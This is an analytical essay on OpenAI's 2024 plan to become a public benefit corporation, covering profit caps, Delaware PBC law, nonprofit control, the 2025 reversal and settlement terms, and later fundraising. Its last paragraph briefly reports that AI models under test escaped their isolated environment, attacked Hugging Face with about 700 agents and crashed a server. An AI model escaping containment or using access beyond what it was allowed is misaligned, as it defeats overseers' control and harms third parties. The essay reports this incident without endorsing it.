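# OpenAI's December 2024 plan to become a public benefit corporation

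## What the post proposed and the structure it would replace

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. At the end of 2024, that nonprofit still controlled the business that had developed under it. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a blog post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, in which its board of directors described a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of those shares and run a charitable programme. The mission would still be to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The board used AGI to mean a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

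Three months earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) had reported the outline of the plan, which would end the nonprofit's control, leave it with a minority stake and lift the limit on investors' returns. That report relied on unnamed sources, and the December post was the company's first public confirmation, as Hays (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*. OpenAI had already been in talks with regulators in California and Delaware, according to Ghaffary (2024) in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company in August, had asked a federal court to block the change. The nonprofit's board had used its control in November 2023, when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later with the backing of employees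 and investors.

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

OpenAI (2015) said in *Introducing OpenAI* that its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, including Musk, Altman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion.

The donations that the board listed in 2024 total at least $239 million, about a quarter of the original $1 billion. They included $137 million in cash, less than a third of it (under $46 million) from Musk. The rest was computing credits and discounts: $1.8 million from Amazon, and $50 million or more from each of Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The gap does not show that anyone broke a pledge, because the founders had warned in 2015 that they would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the first few years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), a petition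 from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, puts total donations at $130.5 million, slightly less than the board's figure for cash alone.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. So they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, which OpenAI (2019) described in *OpenAI LP* as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could profit from it up to a limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

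First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get any returns above that limit. The round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion in total.

People often quote the 100x figure as though it covered everybody, which it never did. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a short online note, gathers the scraps of public information about what followed. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Press reports in 2023 had the caps rising by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. (A limit growing at that rate doubles in about four years, which makes it a good deal less of a limit.)

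The cap was one of several safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organization's statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on matters, such as payouts, where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) gave lawmakers much the same list to explain why OpenAI would stay focused on its mission, and added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

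The nonprofit also had a two-part economic interest in the company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, describes a capped stake, which the nonprofit received in 2019 in return for assets, and a right to whatever remained once everyone else had reached their caps. That right could be worth nothing or an enormous amount, depending on how well the company did.

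In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to the mission, but wrote that it might update the implementation as the world changed. That left it room to change its structure while keeping the same purpose.

### Public benefit corporations and ordinary shares

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but the statute does not rank the three.

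The statute also gives directors a lot of room. They meet the duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less) can sue over the balance, so members of the public cannot. The company must report to shareholders on its progress every two years. Singh and Kant (2024), in *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation*, quote Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor at Tulane, who said the form has no "real enforcement power behind it". That seems right about the statute alone, so how closely a PBC keeps to its purpose depends mostly on who owns the shares and who picks the directors.

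The form is not exotic. Delaware has allowed it since 2013, and two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, had already adopted it.

Ordinary shares are the stock that most companies issue. Someone who owns 1% of them owns 1% of the company's value to shareholders, however large that value becomes. Under the cap, a first-round investor who had put $10 million into OpenAI could receive at most $1 billion. With ordinary shares, the same investor would keep gaining for as long as the company did. The nonprofit would also gain in proportion to its holding, but ordinary shares would give it no special claim on very large profits.

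### What the board proposed

The board organized its proposal around three objectives. The first was to choose the structure "best for the long-term success of the mission". To do this, the board proposed turning the existing for-profit into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as the public benefit. It said investors were willing to fund OpenAI but wanted conventional equity at the scale of capital it now needed. The plan would keep the mission's wording but change its priority. The 2019 paperwork put the mission ahead of investors' returns, whereas the directors of a PBC have to weigh the two against each other.

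Next, the board wanted to make the nonprofit sustainable. The nonprofit would swap its "significant interest" in the old company for shares in the new one, at a fair valuation set by independent financial advisers. The board expected this to make it one of the best resourced nonprofits in history and to multiply what donors had given "manyfold". Multiplying the donations manyfold would take a far smaller stake than joining the best resourced nonprofits in history. Reuters had reported in September that the restructured business could be worth $150 billion, and at that valuation a 1% stake would be worth more than ten times the cash donations, or about $1.4 billion.

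The last objective was to "equip each arm to do its part". The board said the existing structure did not let it "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" and made it hard for the nonprofit to do anything except control the business. Under the plan, the PBC would run and control OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science.

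The board did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would give up control. Readers had to infer it from the sentence about the PBC running OpenAI. Hays did so the same day, and the inference fits what Reuters had heard in September. The charitable programme drew criticism just as quickly. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic that May, complained that charity in health and education was replacing the much larger aim of making AGI go well. Leike wanted the nonprofit to support AI governance, safety research and help for workers whose jobs are disrupted instead.

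### A plan or a promise

The post opens with the board "evaluating" OpenAI's structure, which commits it to nothing. The objectives refer to "our plan", which states an intention. Most of the sentences that use "will" depend on that plan going ahead. For example, "The PBC will run and control" the business describes a company that did not yet exist. The closest the post comes to a promise is the board's statement that OpenAI had a nonprofit and a for-profit and "will continue to have both", which does not depend on the plan.

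The post also gave no timetable, and Reuters had noted that the nonprofit's board would have to approve any change. Journalists read the post in two ways, both fair. *Fortune* published an article by Ghaffary in which OpenAI "considers" a change and, three hours later, one by Hays in which it "confirms" one.

The statements that a later reader can check against events are these:

| What the board stated | How it put it |
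|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps both a nonprofit and a for-profit | "will continue to have both" |
| The for-profit becomes a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares | "our plan is" |
| The PBC takes OpenAI's mission as its public benefit | "our plan is" |
| The nonprofit's interest becomes shares, at a fair valuation by independent advisers | "would take the form of" |
| The nonprofit becomes one of the best resourced in history | "would result in" |
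| The new structure lets OpenAI raise the capital it needs on conventional terms | "will enable" |
| The PBC runs and controls the operations and business | "will run and control" |
| The nonprofit hires leaders and staff for charitable work | "will hire" |

Critics have also sometimes blurred the distinction between a plan and a commitment. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said that OpenAI "had not committed" to making the mission the PBC's public benefit. OpenAI had announced that it planned to do so, though it was not bound to.

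### What the board left out

The board gave neither a percentage nor a value for the nonprofit's stake. It mentioned the profit caps only as part of the existing structure and did not say whether they would remain. Ordinary shares have no cap, which suggests the caps would be removed, and Hays thought any limit on returns was likely to change. Four months later, Not For Private Gain still listed only "Rumored no" in its table of safeguards for whether the caps would survive.

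The board also did not explain who would appoint the PBC's directors. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company, and a nonprofit with a minority of the votes could not decide the outcome alone unless it had some special right. Within a day, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, asked how voting rights would be divided. The post did not mention the majority-independent board that Altman had described to the Senate.

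The post also does not mention the Charter, which states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A duty to stop competing is in tension with a duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests, and the board did not say whether the PBC would keep the commitment.

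The largest omission was who would govern AGI under the new structure. Under the old one, the nonprofit would govern AGI, and investors had no claim on the proceeds because the licences covering OpenAI's other technology did not extend to it. The definition of AGI was also in some doubt. The Decoder relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also tied AGI to at least $100 billion in returns for investors, a very different test from the one in the post's footnote. In the post's closing paragraph, the board described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". If AGI never arrives as a single system, it is hard to see when a rule handing it to the nonprofit would apply.

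## The argument that raising capital required ordinary shares

The board's main reason for changing OpenAI's structure was money. It made the case in the course of telling the company's history and never set out the steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. To carry out its mission, OpenAI has to stay among the leading developers of AI.
2. Staying there takes far more capital than the $10 billion OpenAI estimated in 2019.
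3. Investors who can supply that much want conventional equity.
4. Competitors already raise money on those terms.
5. So OpenAI has to change its structure.

The conclusion is vague because "structure" could mean the company's legal form, the caps on returns or the nonprofit's control. A good argument for changing one of these may not justify changing the others.

### Whether the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI

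The post assumes that OpenAI has to be at the frontier, but *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter signed by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025), points out that building AGI is only one way of pursuing OpenAI's mission. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under the Charter, too, OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI. On this view, falling behind a rival would be a commercial problem but not necessarily a failure of the mission.

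The best reply is in the same Charter, where OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. An organization without a leading model probably has less influence over how others build theirs. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If the structure is only a means to the mission, OpenAI can replace it with a better one.

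Hedley and colleagues replied that this argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors do. They said the main thing setting OpenAI apart was the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. They also questioned OpenAI's record, citing reports of rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. Their objection is strong against the claim that OpenAI must reach AGI first, but weaker against the claim that it should be near the front. The amount of capital the mission needs depends a good deal on which of these the board meant.

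By May 2025 OpenAI had another rationale, which Altman gave in a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. This rationale does not depend on who should build AGI, because it is about serving people who already use ChatGPT. It also sets no obvious limit on how much money OpenAI would need.

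### How much capital OpenAI needed

OpenAI's claim about how much capital it needed is the easiest to accept. By 2024 Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University. That was more than OpenAI's 2019 estimate of the total cost of building artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI did not claim to have achieved.

As evidence, the board cited the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that major companies were investing in AI. That figure measures other companies' spending rather than OpenAI's needs, but a company that wants to keep up with its rivals has to spend roughly as much as they do.

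OpenAI's lawyers returned to the point at the trial. They played recorded depositions from Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, and Tasha McCauley, a former board member, to show that the company's leaders believed they needed massive outside investment to cover computing costs, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Neither was an ally of Altman's, and both told the court that he had at times lied to or misled them, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Their testimony on this point is therefore stronger evidence than Altman's would be.

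### What investors asked for

There is good evidence that investors wanted the profit caps removed. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The money depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years, according to *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024), a Reuters story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Ebrahim adds that the funding would otherwise become debt. OpenAI described similar terms in a court filing that Hedley and colleagues quote. If it failed to simplify its capital structure, some investors could escape funding commitments and others could demand "redemption of invested funds with interest".

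SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made up to $20 billion of investment in OpenAI, half of the total, depend on OpenAI changing its payout rules. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. In December they would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", which means changing the rules for who gets paid, in what order and up to what limit. If OpenAI had not done so by the end of the year (or early 2026, in some circumstances), the second payment would be $10 billion.

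After the change, SoftBank would receive convertible preferred shares. Holders of these shares can recover their original investment ahead of common shareholders, and the shares turn into common stock when the company lists. Start-up investors often get terms like these, so the "conventional equity" that OpenAI's investors wanted differed somewhat from the "ordinary shares" in the board's plan.

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified in May 2026 that restructuring was a condition of the investments by SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, JBizNews reported. The published terms of SoftBank's investment are better evidence than his testimony, and they set a somewhat weaker condition. SoftBank and its partners would still have invested $20 billion, twice OpenAI's 2019 estimate, without any restructuring.

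Conditions like these do not by themselves prove that OpenAI had to change, because OpenAI agreed to them. When the board wrote in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity", it was partly describing a deal OpenAI had made two months earlier, and that deal was one reason keeping the old structure had become so expensive. OpenAI's staff also had an interest in the change, since the caps applied to them too. Hedley and colleagues asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to find out whether the board had formally approved a round with such conditions, and what it knew at the time.

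The investors' demand was real even though OpenAI gave in to it. They could have put their money elsewhere, and OpenAI would presumably have preferred to take it without conditions. But the demand shows only that the caps made capital scarcer or more expensive. To show that OpenAI needed to remove the caps, the board would have to point to money that investors refused to provide under any reasonable cap, and the post does not mention any. Microsoft invested its $13 billion under the capped structure. On this evidence, OpenAI could probably have raised tens of billions of dollars with the caps in place, though hundreds of billions seems much less likely.

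### What competitors' structures show

The "others in this space" whose terms the board wanted to match were presumably Anthropic and xAI. Amazon had invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and xAI raised about $6 billion in December, according to the Oman Observer story. Altman's May 2025 letter cited both companies as evidence that the PBC had become the standard form for AGI developers.

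The description of xAI as a PBC was out of date. xAI incorporated as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 but gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records reported by CNBC and summarized in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. That was seven months before the board published its post and a year before Altman cited xAI. Reuters and Fortune (2025) made the same mistake. The error somewhat weakens the argument, because xAI raised its $6 billion after dropping PBC status, so its investors evidently did not insist on it.

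Anthropic is a better comparison, and it is not an entirely conventional company either. Besides being a PBC, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the business. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees elect some of the directors and would in time elect a majority, although a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust is a weaker check than a nonprofit with outright control, but it is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its court filing that every significant competitor had "a familiar corporate structure". Investors put billions into Anthropic knowing that people other than shareholders would choose much of its board.

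These cases show how separate the choices are:

| Company | PBC? | Caps on returns? | Who has power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | No | Yes | The nonprofit |
| OpenAI, as the board proposed in December 2024 | Yes | Apparently not | Not stated |
| OpenAI since the recapitalization | Yes | No | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
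| xAI after May 2024 | No | No | Shareholders |

Becoming a PBC does not by itself remove a cap, because a Delaware corporation can issue shares with limited payouts. OpenAI could also have renegotiated its caps without becoming a PBC. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) lists two attractions of the form for investors: they already know it from Anthropic, and it does not limit their returns. But almost no company limits its investors' returns. The capital argument is therefore mostly about the caps and has very little to do with the PBC form.

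The argument does even less to justify ending the nonprofit's control. Hedley and colleagues complained that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure meant removing that control, and SoftBank's terms support their complaint. SoftBank named the nonprofit as OpenAI's controlling entity in the same announcement, and its published funding condition covered only the payout rules. Ebrahim notes that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* is a PBC owned by a nonprofit institute. It is only a partial precedent, because a local newspaper does not have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

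Some people in finance did think control mattered. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, called having the PBC run OpenAI's business "the critical step the company needs to make" to continue raising funds. But in May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control, while the profit caps would still go. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", Fortune reported, but also said that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). The recapitalization that October combined nonprofit control with uncapped shares. The Foundation controls the PBC, and all stockholders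 share proportionally in any increase in its value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure* page.

### Capital raised since, and the planned listing

SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, raising its stake to about 11%, according to RTTNews' *SoftBank Completes $22.5 Bln Second Closing Investment In OpenAI*. Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI completed a funding round in March 2026 with $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That round was more than 18 times as large as the October 2024 round.

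SoftBank is paying its committed investment in instalments, and it borrowed all of the $10 billion that it paid on 1 July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Even so, the board's prediction about raising capital looks right so far. Ebrahim, who thinks the restructuring served the public badly, agrees that it succeeded in attracting investment. It is harder to say how much the ordinary shares helped, because OpenAI had also become a much more valuable business.

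The next step is a public listing, but the planned date keeps changing. In April 2026 OpenAI was aiming for the fourth quarter of that year, at a reported valuation of $852 billion, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*. Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reported that in August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. A month later OpenAI ruled out 2026 and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Safety may well have been a reason, but Dina had also reported that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, and either would make a company hesitate to list.

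Brockman said on 4 November that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Anthropic had already gone public by then.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been trying to raise more money privately, with less success than in the spring. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. OpenAI then cut its target to $20 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge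 fund site HedgeCo.Net, reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early November, after some investors reduced their allocations. The round was still incomplete on 1 December. HedgeCo.Net linked the smaller target to investors' doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips will earn an adequate return, a problem that uncapped shares do not solve.

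## Whether the nonprofit would still control the company

The December 2024 plan appeared to end both the profit caps and the nonprofit's control, though OpenAI could have removed the caps and kept the nonprofit in control. How much the nonprofit stood to lose depends on which of several meanings of "control" is used.

### Four kinds of control

Owning shares gives the nonprofit a stake in the company's value and some votes. Appointing directors lets it choose who makes the big decisions, and directing management lets it make them itself. A legal duty to the mission binds the people making those decisions, no matter who chose them.

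Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to "control and govern" the business, according to an OpenAI web page that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in a follow-up to its April letter. The operating agreement for the business put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

An owner can have some of these powers without the others. The group also quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that describes shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject major transactions. But a shareholder with 60% of the votes can't directly cancel a product launch it dislikes, and has to replace the directors and hope the new ones cancel it.

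| Kind of control | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since the recapitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | A capped stake, plus everything above the caps | Ordinary shares, amount not stated | Ordinary shares, initially 26% |
| Appointing directors | The nonprofit's own board governed the business | Not stated | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Directing management | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, but a Foundation committee can halt releases |
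| Duty to the mission | Ahead of profit | Weighed against other interests | Weighed against other interests, except on safety and security |

### What the December post would have changed

The board wrote that the PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. Taken literally, this means only that the PBC's board would direct management, as a company's board normally does. The nonprofit could still have appointed the PBC's board.

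Later evidence suggests that OpenAI did not intend the nonprofit to keep control under the December 2024 plan. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit's directors had decided "this month" that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025) wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* that the original plan would "remove the current nonprofit entity from overseeing the for-profit activities".

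The board complained that its legal duty did not let it "directly consider" the interests of OpenAI's financiers. *Not for Private Gain*, by Hedley and colleagues, replied that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission. It could not favour investors at the mission's expense. Considering their interests "directly" therefore meant counting investors' returns as a reason in their own right. There is a decent case for this, since people who put in billions of dollars may want directors who owe them something. But it means weakening the duty to the mission, which the board never said plainly.

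OpenAI had considered the PBC form before. In 2019, Brockman was asked why the company had not chosen it and said that OpenAI needed to "custom-write rules" for a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control. In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI did not explain why those rules no longer mattered.

### What PBC directors owe, and to whom

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance the mission against other interests. The duty is the same whether the nonprofit or investors appoint a director.

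Not For Private Gain argued that if the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their replacements would face the same circumstances under the same duty and might feel obliged to make the same choice. This probably overstates the problem, because the statute allows directors enough discretion to give the mission a great deal of weight, though it doesn't require them to.

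Section 367 lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. According to the group, there is no reported case in which anyone has used this power to enforce a PBC's public benefit, although the law is more than a decade old. Hedley and colleagues had also warned that the shareholders able to sue would have strong financial reasons to favor profit. That is true of investors, but the nonprofit would also have been a shareholder, and with 2% of the stock it could have sued on behalf of the mission, though the case would have been hard to win.

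The more serious loss was public enforcement of the mission. State attorneys general supervise charities but have no comparable authority over PBCs, so California and Delaware could protect the mission inside OpenAI's business only to the extent that the nonprofit controlled that business.

### The April 2025 letter and OpenAI's defence

The signatories of the April letter included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees. Their main legal objection was that OpenAI's nonprofit exists for one particular purpose, so its directors cannot trade that purpose for other good works. They relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1991 that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. They argued that the nonprofit had no legal power to give up control if doing so threatened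 its purpose.

They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. The comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's importance, because OpenAI has several close rivals, unlike the Manhattan Project. It is still a fair illustration of why a health and education programme would be a poor substitute for a say in how OpenAI builds AGI.

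The letter's signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and to keep the mission legally enforceable. They also wanted most directors to have no financial interest in the business, and the board to have its own staff and budget.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May to a separate petition that nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had sent to Bonta on 9 April. They argued that if OpenAI could not compete, a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. They also pointed to Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla is an imperfect precedent because its foundation owns the whole company, so there are no outside shareholders.

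The lawyers also wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct by the time the lawyers wrote, but the petitioners had written about the December plan, which OpenAI didn't change until almost four weeks later.

Not For Private Gain later complained that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, but this overlooked OpenAI's stated plan to do so. The group's wider objection still holds, because the directors could still have weighed the mission against financial returns.

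### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Jennings had been reviewing the plan since 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published it, and had hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. Both accounts can be true, because even polite talks with an official who can sue put pressure on a company.

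OpenAI at first said very little about what control would involve, but its lawyers were more specific in a letter ten days later. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission.

These powers did not change the directors' duty to the mission. In the Tech Policy Press article *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, the campaigners behind the April letter argued that the mission would still "play a much weaker role". They wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission above every other interest, as the old operating agreement had. They got this in October, but only for decisions about safety and security.

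### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI accepted 20 conditions so that the attorneys general would not object to the recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, describes them most fully, and Delaware announced closely matching terms the next day.

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. These powers do not depend on the Foundation's ordinary shares. The Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

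When making decisions about safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Before the deal closed, OpenAI had said that the mission would "guide" such decisions, which would have left room for other considerations.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

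The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this because it renews the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. But the group added that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The nonprofit did not get back its right to govern AGI. It can influence AGI through the directors it appoints and the safety committee, but it has no separate claim to the technology. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

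OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the result the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". That claim is reasonable if judged only by the power to appoint directors, because even Anthropic's trust was designed to elect only a majority of directors. It is less convincing given who the Foundation's directors are.

### A profitable model that the board thinks unsafe

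Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars, and the directors think it is too dangerous to release.

Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board governed the business and owed its duty to the mission, so it had clear legal authority to refuse to release a model that conflicted with that mission. Investors had agreed in advance that they might lose money this way. If the directors released the model anyway, state attorneys general could take them to court. Refusing was harder in practice because employees and investors could revolt, as they did when the board removed Sam Altman in 2023.

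Under the December proposal, the PBC's directors would have decided whether to release a dangerous but profitable model. Delaware law would probably have protected them if they had refused, and almost as well if they had weighed the danger against the profit and released it. The nonprofit could have objected, voted its shares or perhaps sued. The attorneys general could have done very little.

Under the final structure, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and the PBC's directors cannot treat the lost revenue as a reason to go ahead. Because the committee's members are directors of a charity, the attorneys general can act against them if they allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

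The answer may be different for other kinds of danger. A model that is secure and hard to misuse, but would put millions of people out of work, might not raise a "safety and security" issue. The directors would then go back to balancing competing interests. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

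### Overlapping boards and shareholders' votes

When the recapitalization closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. So when the Foundation's directors decide whether to remove a PBC director, they are mostly judging themselves. Not For Private Gain wrote that the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless" if the directors' main loyalty is to the company. The California agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the PBC's own compliance officer, but this seems unlikely to make much difference.

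Shareholders can also remove directors. The California agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. According to the group's reading of the PBC's certificate, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director while the Foundation holds a large stake. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. If the Foundation sold all its shares, two-thirds of all shares would be enough. The Foundation could still choose the replacement, so investors could not install their own candidate, but they could remove directors who cost them money. Selling its stake would therefore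 weaken the Foundation's control somewhat, even though it would keep the Class N stock.

### How the Foundation has used its powers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's removal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, though his quick return gives some support to Weissman's argument.

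Kolter gave better evidence against it in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but did not know when or why the committee had acted. Those details matter because delaying a minor release for two weeks is much easier than stopping a flagship product.

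The committee's role in a more serious case is unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July.

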